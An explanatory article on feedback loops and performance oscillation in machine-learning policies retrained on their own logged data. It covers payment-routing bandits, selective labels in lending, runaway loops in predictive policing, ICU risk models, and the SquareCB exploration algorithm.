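# Feedback loops and performance oscillation in deployed policies retrained on their own data

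## How a deployed policy comes to train on its own data

Many companies use machine learning to make the same kind of decision millions of times, such as which article to put at the top of a news page or how to submit a card payment to a bank. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action, possibly at random, given what the system knows about a case. Customers and banks change, so a company usually replaces its policy regularly. It records what the policy did and how each case turned out, trains a new model on those records, and builds the next policy on that model. Each trained and deployed version is a *generation*. From the second generation on, each version is trained on data that earlier versions shaped.

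Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes retraining as a closed loop between model and data. Each turn of the loop is meant to produce a better policy, but a generation can do worse than the one before it, and in principle good and bad generations can alternate with no outside cause. Engineers have known about the general hazard for years. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, list hidden feedback loops among the risks in live systems at Google. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, then built a general-purpose Microsoft service around the loop, with four parts: explore, log, learn and deploy.

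### One payment, many ways to submit it

*Optimizing payment conversion rates with contextual multi-armed bandits* (van Rooijen, 2020), by a data scientist at the global payments processor Adyen, describes several choices the company has to make before a shopper's bank approves or declines a card payment. Adyen can require the shopper to confirm their identity through 3D Secure, the major card networks' authentication technology. Some banks insist on this for every payment, others only for certain amounts, and a few cannot support it. Adyen can also put the name and address fields in the bank's preferred format, or retry immediately when the bank's system is overloaded. Each combination of choices is one *action*, and the *reward* is 1 if the bank authorizes the payment and 0 if it does not.

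Adyen used to answer these questions with A/B tests, one for each pairing of merchant and bank. Splitting the tests by more features, such as the payment amount, left groups too small to give a significant result. The winning option also stayed in use until somebody reran the test, even if the bank had changed something in the meantime.

So Adyen recast the task as a *contextual bandit*, a decision problem in which the system receives a case, picks one action and observes the reward of that action only. ("Bandit" comes from the one-armed bandits of a casino, with a gambler choosing among several slot machines that look identical but pay differently.) The loop then runs like this:

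1. Engineers deploy generation $k$ of the policy, written $\pi_k$.
2. A payment arrives with features $x$: amount, card type, bank and so on. The policy picks action $a$ with probability $\pi_k(a \mid x)$.
3. The system logs the features, the action and, once the bank has answered, the reward $r$. Ideally it also logs the *propensity*, the probability $p = \pi_k(a \mid x)$ with which the policy made that choice.
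4. After some days the team takes the most recent stretch of logs, the *training window*, and discards anything older.
5. A supervised learning routine fits a *reward model* $\hat f(x,a)$ to the window. The model predicts the chance of success for each action on a given payment.
6. Engineers deploy generation $k+1$, which mostly picks the action with the highest prediction, and the loop starts again.

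The records from step 3 are *logged feedback*, and they can be hard to store correctly. If a later business rule overrides the policy's choice, the log may record the final action instead of the one the policy chose. The log may also point to a database entry that has changed by the time training starts. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, lists both among the common failures, along with wrongly recorded probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes production systems as recording the propensity for each logged action and correcting for it during learning.

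Most deployed bandit algorithms cannot update after every reward, as textbook ones do. *Maximizing Success Rate of Payment Routing using Non-stationary Bandits* (Chaudhary, Rai and Gupta, 2023) describes a similar loop for routing payments at the fantasy-sports company Dream11, where the outcome comes back within 15 to 30 seconds. At the recommendation company Outbrain it takes several minutes, and by then the model may have made tens or hundreds of thousands of further decisions, according to *Productization Challenges of Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Abensur, Lempel and colleagues, 2019). Retraining schedules vary even more. The coding company Cursor can ship a new version of its Composer model every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), while Adyen retrains weekly.

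The length of the training window and the time between retrainings determine how quickly a policy's own data replaces its predecessor's. *Contextual Bandits in Payment Processing* (Vangara and Egg, 2025), a later paper from Adyen, describes a training set of 180 million payments from 30 days and a policy retrained every 7 days. Suppose a new policy takes over all traffic and each retraining uses the latest 30 days of data. At the first retraining, 7 of the 30 days, or 23%, come from the new policy. By the fifth, all of them do. A mistake that the old data would have corrected can therefore take a month to appear.

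### Full and partial feedback

Ordinary supervised learning is easier because each label provides *full feedback*. If a classifier guesses "cat" for a photograph labeled "dog", that label can be used to score every other possible guess about the photograph too, including guesses by models that haven't been built yet.

A payment gives only *partial feedback*. If the bank declines a payment that Adyen sent without 3D Secure, the log has a 0 for that action and a blank for all the others. (Slivkins calls this "bandit feedback" and uses "partial feedback" for an in-between case, such as a shop that makes a sale and can infer that the customer would also have bought at any lower price.) Swaminathan and Joachims's *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) is based on the point that learning from such logs is fundamentally different from supervised learning.

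*OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router that sends each request to one of several language models. It is first trained offline on data that give the reward of every candidate model for each request. Once deployed, it can keep learning, but this is harder because it gets reward data only for the model it chose.

### What the fitting step minimizes

The usual recipe for supervised learning is *empirical risk minimization*. Given $n$ examples with features $x_i$ and true labels $y_i$, choose the function $h$ that has the lowest average error on them:

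$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i,\, h(x_i)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. The recipe assumes that the examples fairly represent the cases the function will face. Applied to a bandit log, the label becomes the reward, and the logged action joins the inputs:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(r_i,\, f(x_i, a_i)\big), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_k(\cdot \mid x_i)$$

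The formula looks almost the same, but the actions $a_i$ came from the deployed policy. Averaged over many logs, the quantity that the learner minimizes is

$$\mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \pi_k(a \mid x)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(r, f(x,a)) \mid x, a\big]$$

so the old policy's probabilities act as weights on the new model's errors. If $\pi_k$ sends 98% of some group of payments through action A and 2% through action B, errors about B make up a fiftieth of the weight. Yet the next policy has to compare A with B, and for that comparison an error about B does exactly as much damage as an error about A. An action that the policy never takes has weight zero, and the model's prediction for it is pure extrapolation.

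A step in Hardt's analysis shows that changing how often each kind of case appears does not change the best prediction for any one kind, as long as none disappears altogether. The same is true for pairs of case and action. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit every pair separately, training on a skewed log would give the same predictions as training on a balanced one.

Real logs quickly run short of data, though. Suppose action A succeeds 90% of the time and action B 93%, and the log holds 98,000 payments sent by A and 2,000 by B. The standard error on B's success rate is about 0.6 percentage points, small enough to detect B's three-point advantage. But the best action depends on the bank, and if the payments are spread evenly over 50 banks, each bank has only 40 payments sent by B, and the standard error rises to about 4 points. At some banks, B will look worse than A by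 chance. A policy that always takes the action with the higher prediction then stops using B at those banks and collects no new data there to correct the mistake. Agarwal and colleagues' leading example of failure is a system that reinforces its own biased decisions because it doesn't explore.

### Epsilon-greedy exploration

*Exploration* means choosing an action other than the one predicted best, which yields data about the chosen action. The most common scheme in industry is *epsilon-greedy*, in which the policy takes the action with the highest predicted reward with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and picks uniformly at random from all $N$ available actions with probability $\varepsilon$.

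The random pick sometimes lands on the best-predicted action anyway, with probability $1/N$. The share of decisions that really go to another action, the *effective exploration rate*, is therefore

$$\varepsilon\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

At a nominal exploration rate of 6%, the policy takes an action other than its preferred one on 3% of payments if there are two actions, 4.5% if there are four, and 5.6% if there are fifteen. It also tries each alternative less often as the number of actions grows. With fifteen actions, it tries each alternative on only 0.4% of payments, or one in 250.

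At Adyen the number of eligible actions ranges from 2 to 15, with a median of 4, because contracts, card-network rules and fraud checks exclude some actions. Vangara and Egg measured an effective rate of 3.41% for a nominal 6%, 2.3% for 4% and 0.7% for 1%. The effective rates are below the nominal ones, as the formula predicts, but the gap at 6% is larger than it should be. If the median is 4, at least half the payments have a rate of 4.5% or more and the rest have at least 3%, so the average should be at least 3.75%. Perhaps the median was calculated on different traffic from the test.

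The definition of $\varepsilon$ also varies between papers. Van Rooijen's 2020 version drew exploratory picks only from the *remaining* actions, so the nominal and effective rates were equal. Chaudhary and colleagues assign $\varepsilon$ to each payment gateway separately, which makes the effective rate $(N-1)\varepsilon$. Random picks may not be the only source of exploration. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) reports a live test with five push messages and a 10% uniformly random slice. By the formula, 8% of decisions went to a message other than the main algorithm's pick, but that algorithm, LinUCB, also explores by favouring actions it is still uncertain about.

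Uniform exploration is simple and works with any reward model, but it tries clearly bad actions as often as promising ones. With a fixed $\varepsilon$, it never stops doing so, and total *regret*, the reward lost relative to the best policy, grows in proportion to the number of exploratory actions. To reduce this loss, other schemes explore more where the predicted gap between actions is small.

### Four patterns across generations

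Give each generation a score, say the number of payments authorized out of every hundred. The scores below are invented.

| Pattern | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 | Gen. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 88.0 | 89.0 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| Drift | 90.0 | 89.8 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| Runaway amplification | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.7 | 89.3 | 88.5 | 86.9 |
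| Oscillation | 90.0 | 88.8 | 90.1 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 88.8 |

In *steady improvement*, the outcome the designers want, gains shrink as the policy nears the best it can do. *Drift* is slow movement in one direction, usually down, that neither settles nor speeds up. In *runaway amplification*, each change causes a larger one of the same kind. In *oscillation*, better and worse generations alternate repeatedly because of the loop itself, not noise or outside change.

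Drift and runaway amplification look alike over the first three generations, so telling them apart takes longer. A runaway loop may also not show up in the score at all. In Hardt's example, a video platform gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted watch time, which raises their actual watch time. The predictions therefore partly confirm themselves, and the score looks good.

Oscillation has the most look-alikes. If the world changes steadily and engineers retrain only when performance falls too low, performance follows a sawtooth, declining until each retraining restores it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) draw this curve in *Position* for policies that stay fixed between retrainings. In a sawtooth, the decline happens within a generation and retraining fixes it, whereas in true oscillation retraining produces the bad generation. The sawtooth matches Van Rooijen's report of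 a streaming company where performance varied over about two months, with clearer gains after each retraining. Van Rooijen attributes the variation mainly to real-world changes.

Noise looks even more like oscillation. If three successive scores are independent random draws from the same distribution, the second is the highest or lowest of the three two-thirds of the time. A single dip and recovery is therefore weak evidence of any real effect.

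Feedback loops can produce oscillation even without noise or outside change. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (Koller and Parr, 2013) gives an example small enough to check by hand. There are four positions in a row, and the middle two give a reward. At each step a policy moves left or right, and the move succeeds 90% of the time. The best policy moves toward the middle from both ends. Suppose the starting policy is "always go right", which spends 89% of its time at the right-hand end and about 1% in the two left-hand positions combined. The procedure fits a parabola to the long-run value of each position, weighting errors by how often the policy visits that position. The parabola fits well on the right but badly on the left, where it ranks the end position above its neighbour, so the policy that looks best is "always go left". By symmetry, the next fit gives "always go right" again,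 and the two policies alternate forever. With equal weights on all four positions, the same procedure finds the best policy in two rounds.

Unlike a card payment, this is a planning problem, in which each move determines where the next decision takes place. The problem still has the same source as in the fitting formula above, where the current policy's behaviour sets the weights for the next model. *Approximate Kalman Filter Q-Learning for Continuous State-Space MDPs* (2013) describes a second factor in a related method, which can "ping-pong" between policies because it discards what it learned in earlier rounds and so has nothing to damp the oscillation.

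## Three ways a policy changes the data it learns from

A deployed policy can change the data used to retrain it in three ways. In *selection*, the policy determines which outcomes are observed, which skews the data even if customers and banks never react to its choices. In *changed outcomes*, its actions alter the outcomes themselves. In *changed arrivals*, it alters the mix of later cases. A remedy for one of these often does nothing for the others.

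### Five loops and some awkward cases

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a finer division, checked against 24 papers. It follows one case through a decision system. A person arrives from a wider population with some attribute that matters, such as the ability to repay a loan. The system measures features that stand in for that attribute, such as a credit score, then predicts an outcome and makes a decision. Once the real outcome is known, the case may join the training data. The decision can feed back into any of these stages except the prediction, which gives five loops.

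| Loop | What the decision changes | Example from lending | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes in | People from a group with many rejections stop applying | Changed arrivals |
| Individual | The person's real attributes | A loan improves or damages the borrower's finances | Changed arrivals, if the person returns |
| Feature | The measured features | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | Changed arrivals, if the person returns |
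| Outcome | How this case turns out | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Changed outcomes |
| ML model | Which labelled cases enter the training data | The lender sees repayment only on loans it made | Selection |

The individual and feature loops fit the three mechanisms least neatly. A borrower who repays and returns with a higher score is the same person, but the lender's model treats them as a new case with different features. It also matters whether the borrower's finances improved or only the score did. Someone who opens extra credit lines just to raise their score is no more likely to repay, so the same score now predicts repayment less well. If the loan improved the borrower's finances, the old relationship between score and repayment may still hold. Pagan and colleagues note that many papers do not clearly separate these two kinds of change.

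Adyen's actions constantly change the outcomes of card payments, since requiring 3D Secure can affect whether a bank approves a payment. This is harmless in itself, because the reward model is supposed to learn the effect of the action. But if a model predicts outcomes from the features alone, it mixes the effects of past decisions with the effects of the features.

Police patrols can affect crime records in two opposing ways. If patrols only discover crimes, they affect which crimes enter the records, and more records attract more patrols, which engineers call a reinforcing loop. If patrols also deter crime, there is less to find where they go, which creates a balancing loop. Pagan and colleagues warn against assuming that only reinforcing loops cause trouble, as engineers often do. A balancing loop can be unstable and may then oscillate, while a limit somewhere in the system can make a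 reinforcing loop settle.

### A lender who sees only its own borrowers

Lenders have a harder version of Adyen's problem because they get no result for applicants they turn down. Adyen gets a result for every payment, though only for the action it took. Outcomes observed only for accepted cases are called *selective labels*, and they also occur in hiring and bail decisions.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example of how badly this can go. In it, 90% of applicants have the feature $x = -1$, 10% have $x = 1$, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has a single parameter $\theta$, which ranges from 0 to some maximum $B$. It predicts repayment with probability $\sigma(\theta x)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the lender accepts anyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%.

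If the lender could see what every applicant would have done, its average loss would be

$$0.9\log(1+e^{\theta}) + 0.1\log(1+e^{-\theta})$$

This increases with $\theta$ over the whole range, so the best choice is $\theta = 0$. The model then gives everybody a 50% chance and the lender accepts them all.

Now suppose the lender starts with $\theta = 0.5$. Applicants with $x=-1$ get a predicted repayment probability of 38%, so the lender rejects them, and its records contain only people with $x = 1$, all of whom repaid. On those records the loss is $\log(1+e^{-\theta})$, which falls as $\theta$ rises. Retraining therefore moves the model to $\theta = B$, the wrong end of its range. Every later retraining leaves it there, so the lender keeps rejecting 90% of its applicants, even though the world has not changed and the data contain no noise.

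The example depends on a very crude model that cannot express the fact that everybody repays. If the model also had an intercept that could range from 0 to $B$, two retrainings would be enough for it to rate every applicant as likely to repay. The example is therefore a worst case, and real lenders may be far from it.

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy uses the features of rejected applicants, which the lender still has. Suppose the lender doesn't know the probability $\alpha(x)$ that a rejected applicant would have repaid, but can say that it lies between $l(x)$ and $u(x)$. Write $\ell(x,1,\theta)$ for the model's loss if the applicant repays, $\ell(x,0,\theta)$ for its loss if they don't, and $\Delta$ for the first minus the second. The expected loss is then

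$$\ell(x,0,\theta) + \alpha(x)\,\Delta$$

This is a straight line in $\alpha(x)$, so its highest value must be at $l(x)$ or $u(x)$. The *worst-case loss* is a smooth function that always lies a little above the higher of the two:

$$\bar\ell(x,\theta) = \ell(x,0,\theta) + \log\left(e^{l(x)\Delta} + e^{u(x)\Delta}\right)$$

At each retraining, the lender uses the ordinary loss for people it accepted and the worst-case loss for those it rejected. For logistic regression, the new model then differs from the one that full information would have produced by at most

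$$\frac{R}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-O)\,(u(X)-l(X))\big]$$

Here $O$ is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for rejected ones, $R$ is the largest possible size of the feature vector, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly curved the loss is. The difference shrinks if the lender rejects fewer people or can narrow the range between $l$ and $u$.

Errors can build up over many retrainings, but only up to a limit. Let $\kappa$ be the largest error that a single retraining can add. Suppose that retraining with full information would multiply the model's distance from the *stable point*, the model that such retraining leaves unchanged, by at most $\eta < 1$ each time. Then the distance is at most $\kappa/(1-\eta)$ plus an amount that shrinks toward zero. The first term is $2\kappa$ for $\eta = 0.5$ and $10\kappa$ for $\eta = 0.9$. The model may never settle, because it could keep moving within this bound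 or even cycle.

The lender can narrow the range by assuming that similar people repay at similar rates. If applicants with a score of 60 repay 70% of the time, and the rate changes by at most two percentage points per point of score, then applicants with a score of 55 repay between 60% and 80% of the time.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on FICO credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. A loan raised a borrower's score if they were more likely than not to repay, and lowered it otherwise. The average width of the range for rejected applicants fell quickly from 1, which means no knowledge, to about 0.1, and ended at 0.08. The final model was 0.212 from the stable point, closer than the model from any other method without access to all the labels. Retraining on accepted applicants alone ended further away, and pooling three rounds of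 them did almost exactly as badly, presumably because none of the three included people like those the lender rejects.

That test assumed that the lender knew how fast repayment rates change between similar applicants, which a lender with a fixed cutoff can't learn from its own borrowers. When the researchers estimated this rate from 2,000 applicants accepted at random, they got 0.287 instead of the true 0.15. Using the estimate increased the distance from the stable point to 0.363 but raised the loss by only 0.001, so the distances may overstate how much the differences between methods matter.

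A lender may also fail to notice that anything is wrong. In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) call a group *censored* if every generation of the model rejects it, so that its outcomes never enter the training data. In their main simulation, the group made up 15% of the population, and the starting data included none of its members who had repaid. The system approved 0% of the group over 12 rounds of lending and retraining, compared with 58.6% when the starting data was representative.

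The problem was not visible in the lender's own records, which were the only data it had. Chien and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter. On the lender's records, the censoring system scored 0.795 and the healthy one 0.779, but on an unbiased sample they scored 0.671 and 0.777. The pattern was similar in six other simulated populations, where approval rates for the group were between 0% and 2.7% with censoring and between 34% and 66% without it.

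Noisy labels can start the same process. Suppose 70 out of 100 people in a group would repay, but the records wrongly show 40% of those repayments as defaults. The lender sees 42 repayments out of 100, concludes that the group is below its 50% cutoff, and stops lending to it. In another simulation, Chien and colleagues made a one-time adjustment to the first model, such as a lender might make in a recession, and all later generations kept rejecting the group. A bad generation can remove the data needed to correct it, so the next one may not recover as it would in an oscillation.

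One remedy they tested was *recourse*, which means telling rejected applicants what they could change to be accepted. This raised the group's approval rate in the main simulation to 41.6%. Recourse in effect uses a feature loop to correct a selection loop, and it works less well when people can change their features without becoming more likely to repay.

A lender may stop learning even if it makes the best possible decisions. In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) considers applicants who all look alike and share an unknown probability of repaying. If the lender values later profits less than present ones, its best policy is to be lenient at first, become stricter as evidence builds up, and stop lending for good if its estimate falls below the current cutoff. It then gets no more data, so an unlucky run of early defaults can permanently exclude a group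 that was worth lending to. If the lender cares only about its long-run average profit, it should always keep some chance of accepting applicants.

### Sending police where the records point

Selection can also run away, if a system counts what it finds without allowing for how often it looked. The best-known example concerns software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled it with one officer, two neighbourhoods called A and B, and an urn of coloured balls:

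1. The urn starts with one ball for each past crime on record, red for A and black for B.
2. Each day, somebody draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood, and puts the ball back.
3. The officer finds a crime there with probability $\lambda_A$ or $\lambda_B$, the true crime rate.
4. If the officer finds one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

The share of red balls is the system's estimate of A's share of all crime. If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the estimate settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every final share is equally likely.

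If the rates differ, the outcome is more extreme. When a fraction $x$ of the balls are red, the probability that the next added ball is red is

$$\frac{x\lambda_A}{x\lambda_A + (1-x)\lambda_B}$$

If A has less crime than B, the probability that the next added ball is red, for A, is always smaller than A's current share $x$, so that share tends to keep falling. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, and an urn that starts half red and half black, the next added ball is black with probability 52.4%. Once black balls make up 52.4% of the urn, that probability rises to 54.8%. Ensign and colleagues prove that the system ends up sending the officer only to B.

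With rates this close, though, it would take a very long time, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills up. Ignoring chance variation, the number of black balls would have to grow about 30-billion-fold before A's share fell from 50% to 10%. Discarding old records speeds this up because the urn stays small and each new ball keeps its influence.

In their simulations, Ensign and colleagues removed each ball with 1% probability each day. They used police records from Oakland and estimates of daily drug use in two areas, 3.69 incidents in one and 2.82 in the other. The correct share of police for the busier area was 56.7%, but over 1,000 days its share in the urn model moved toward 100%. They report similar results without removing balls.

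Crimes that residents report are less of a problem, because in this model the reports come in regardless of where the officer goes. When reported and discovered crimes carried equal weight, the error shrank but didn't disappear. Putting the Oakland rates into Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier area about 60% of the police instead of 56.7%, which is a bias but hardly a runaway feedback loop.

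They correct the loop by discarding some of the discovered crimes. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the system ignores 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. The expected number of new red balls per day is then $x\lambda_A(1-x)$, and of black balls $(1-x)\lambda_B x$. These are in the correct ratio, $\lambda_A : \lambda_B$. But with equal crime rates and a 90:10 split, the system keeps only 18% of the crimes the officer finds. Wei writes that importance sampling can correct the loop. This method can keep all the records and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas.

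Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial system that Los Angeles and other US cities used at the time. It trained on the previous 180 days of records. Without the correction, its allocations varied widely between runs and didn't settle near the right value. With the correction, they fluctuated around the right value but remained noisy. All of these results assume that officers discover crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to the true crime rate. The researchers warn that their correction may fail otherwise. It can't help, for example, if police record more crimes per visit in one neighbourhood than in another for the same amount of actual crime.

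Adyen's reward model should avoid this kind of runaway feedback because it predicts the success rate per attempt. Sending more payments through an action adds recorded successes but doesn't raise the success rate. The policing model would also avoid it if it divided crimes by visits. Adyen's model still has too little data on rarely used actions.

### Why a prevented death looks like a low-risk patient

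When doctors act on a prediction, they can prevent the outcome it predicted. Suppose a model predicts that a patient in intensive care will probably die, doctors step in, and the patient survives. The record now shows a patient with alarming test results who lived. A model retrained on many such records will underestimate how dangerous those test results are.

This can produce a true oscillation. Suppose that 40% of patients with certain test results die without extra treatment, and that treatment lowers this to 20%. The hospital treats patients whose predicted risk is above 30%.

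- Generation 1 predicts a 40% risk and raises the alarm. Doctors treat these patients and 20% die.
- Generation 2, trained only on those records, predicts 20% and stays silent. Doctors don't give the extra treatment and 40% die.
- Generation 3 learns that the risk is 40% and raises the alarm again.

For every 1,000 such patients, 200 more die in each even-numbered generation than in the one before it, even though the patients don't change and there is no noise. The cycle occurs only if doctors rely entirely on the alarm, the training window covers only one generation, and the model doesn't take treatment into account.

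Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, looked for this kind of damage using data on 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They simulated models in use, varying how often clinicians acted on the predictions and how well the interventions worked. To compare models, they set each one to catch 90% of the cases it was meant to detect and measured its *specificity*, the share of other patients for whom it raised no alarm. After a single retraining, a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, so it raised more false alarms.

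A model can perform worse even if nobody retrains it on the results of its own predictions. When the simulated hospital introduced a model for acute kidney injury before training one to predict death, the death model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When both were in use at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The evidence for the basic mechanism is therefore fairly strong, at least in simulation. But one retraining is too few to show whether good and bad generations would alternate, and hospitals rarely know in advance how often clinicians will follow a model's advice.

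Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every setting, and suggested that hospitals may have to record when a model has been in use. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking which patients are affected by predictions. Such records would let a model separate the patient's condition from the effect of treatment, as Adyen's model does with payments. This works only if some similar patients go without the treatment. If doctors treat everyone the model flags, nobody can see what would have happened without treatment, and the problem of changed outcomes becomes a selection problem.

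A model's mistaken predictions can also change the data it later learns from. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, point out that clinicians who change their decisions because of an imperfect model also change the distribution of outcomes in future data. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), the same team warns that updates can amplify a model's errors. For instance, if a doctor enters a wrong diagnosis because a model suggested it, the next version of the model will learn from that diagnosis as if it were correct.

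Selection caused feedback loops in medicine before machine learning was used there. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how doctors may be less likely to diagnose a disease in a group they believe to be at low risk. Fewer diagnoses then seem to confirm the belief, which can widen the gap in diagnosis between groups even if their true risks are the same.

### When dissatisfied users leave

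A policy can also change its future data by driving people away. Pagan and colleagues give the example of a voice assistant that works badly for non-native speakers. If some stop using it, the company collects less non-native speech, so the next version may understand these speakers even less well and more of them may leave.

In one simulation, an online platform had 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size. Each user's interest in a certain video was scored from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. The platform recommended the video to users it predicted had a more than 50% chance of clicking on it. The others left, and new users replaced them. The larger a group's share of the platform, the more likely a newcomer was to come from that group. After 10,000 steps, group 2 had shrunk from 504 users to 89, and it stayed at about that level.

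The fall in group 2 probably comes mainly from uninterested people leaving, and only a little from the snowball effect of a changing mix of newcomers. If interest follows a bell curve with the standard deviation of 0.15 used in the simulation, only about 9% of group 2 have an interest above 0.5, compared with 91% of group 1. Even if newcomers came equally from both groups, group 2 would end up with about 9% of the users, close to the 89 in the simulation. The simulation can't show how many real users would leave over poor recommendations.

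Losing users could still mislead the platform's engineers. As uninterested people leave, the average interest of those who remain rises, and the click rate should rise too. A new generation of the policy can then seem better than the last because the people it served badly have left and are no longer counted.

Pagan and colleagues ran a similar simulation for each of the other four loops, and none ended in oscillation. In one, the platform began by underestimating group 2's interest by 0.2, but observing more clicks corrected its measurements, and after 50,000 steps the error was close to zero. In the selection loop, the platform learned about a user's interest only if it recommended the video. Its predictions soon became accurate for group 1 but took much longer for group 2, where they improved only because chance variation led the platform to recommend the video to a few users.

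## How regression oracles turn predictions into actions

Some algorithms, unlike epsilon-greedy, use the reward model's predictions to decide how often to try each action. The predictions come from a *regression oracle*, which is any supervised regression routine that takes logged cases, actions and rewards and returns a reward model. The algorithm doesn't depend on how the routine works, so a company can use whatever predicts best on its data, such as a linear model, decision trees or a neural network, and switch to a better one later without changing how the policy explores.

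Researchers first tried oracles for cost-sensitive classification instead of regression, as in *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2011). Such an oracle takes past cases with a reward for every action, estimated where it wasn't observed, and finds the policy with the highest total reward. Like a regression oracle, it is modular, so the algorithm benefits immediately from any advance in classification. But the search is typically NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time, and in practice engineers approximated it with regression.

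*Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (Foster, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) introduced RegCB, an algorithm that chooses actions by calling a regression routine directly. It uses the set of models whose squared error on the log is close to the lowest possible. For each new case, it finds the highest and lowest reward that any of these models predicts for each action. One version takes the action with the highest upper limit, and another picks at random among all actions that could still be the best. RegCB can find an action's upper limit without listing the models. It adds an invented record in which the action earned an impossibly high reward of 2, and raises that record's weight until the fit to the real data gets worse by a set amount.

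RegCB matched or beat competing algorithms in nearly all of the team's experiments, but it can fail badly. Suppose that action A succeeds 90% of the time at each of 1,000 banks and action B never succeeds. The algorithm starts with the correct model and 1,000 wrong ones. Each wrong model makes a single error, predicting that B is certain to succeed at a different bank. Trying B at one bank rules out only one wrong model, so the optimistic version has to try B at all 1,000 banks. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of models, while the best possible regret grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models.

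### SquareCB step by step

Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, removed this weakness with a simpler algorithm called SquareCB. It does without upper and lower limits and uses a formula that Abe and Long proposed for linear models in 1999. With $K$ available actions, each decision goes like this:

1. The oracle predicts the reward $\hat y_a$ of every action $a$ for the case at hand.
2. The algorithm finds the action $b$ with the highest prediction.
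3. It gives every other action the probability
$$p(a) = \frac{1}{K + \gamma\,(\hat y_b - \hat y_a)}$$
4. Action $b$ gets the remaining probability.
5. The policy draws an action at random with these probabilities and observes its reward.
6. The oracle updates its model with the case, the action and the reward.

The number $\gamma$ sets how strongly the policy favours the best-predicted action. Here are the probabilities for a payment with four possible actions:

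| Predicted success | Gap to the best | Probability at $\gamma$ = 1,000 | Probability at $\gamma$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | none | 90.0% | 98.7% |
| 0.93 | 0.01 | 7.1% | 0.96% |
| 0.89 | 0.05 | 1.9% | 0.20% |
| 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.96% | 0.10% |

The policy explores on about 10% of such payments at $\gamma$ = 1,000 and on 1.3% at $\gamma$ = 10,000. If the predictions are right, exploring at $\gamma$ = 1,000 loses 0.26 successes per 100 payments. Epsilon-greedy with the same amount of exploration would lose 0.53, because a third of its exploration would go to the worst action.

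The policy also explores more when the predictions are closer together. If the predictions for all three alternatives were 0.10 below the highest, the policy would explore on 2.9% of payments at $\gamma$ = 1,000. If all four predictions were equal, it would choose each action 25% of the time.

### Why the formula works

Foster and Rakhlin's guarantee limits the policy's regret in terms of the oracle's prediction error. Let $f^*(x,a)$ be the true expected reward, and suppose that over $T$ decisions the oracle's squared errors on the chosen actions add up to at most $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)$:

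$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat y_t - f^*(x_t,a_t)\big)^2 \le \mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)$$

If $\gamma = \sqrt{KT/(\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)+\log(2/\delta))}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the total regret is at most

$$4\sqrt{KT\cdot \mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)} + 8\sqrt{KT\log(2/\delta)}$$

For simple models, the oracle's total error grows with the logarithm of $T$. Total regret then grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per decision shrinks toward zero. A comparable version of epsilon-greedy has regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

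The proof takes one decision at a time. Suppose the policy rates action A best, but B is really better. Let $u$ be B's predicted gap and $e$ the amount by which the model underrates B. If the model is right about A, choosing A costs $e-u$. The policy tries B with probability $1/(K+\gamma u)$, and a short calculation shows that

$$e - u \;\le\; \frac{K}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{4}\cdot\frac{e^2}{K+\gamma u}$$

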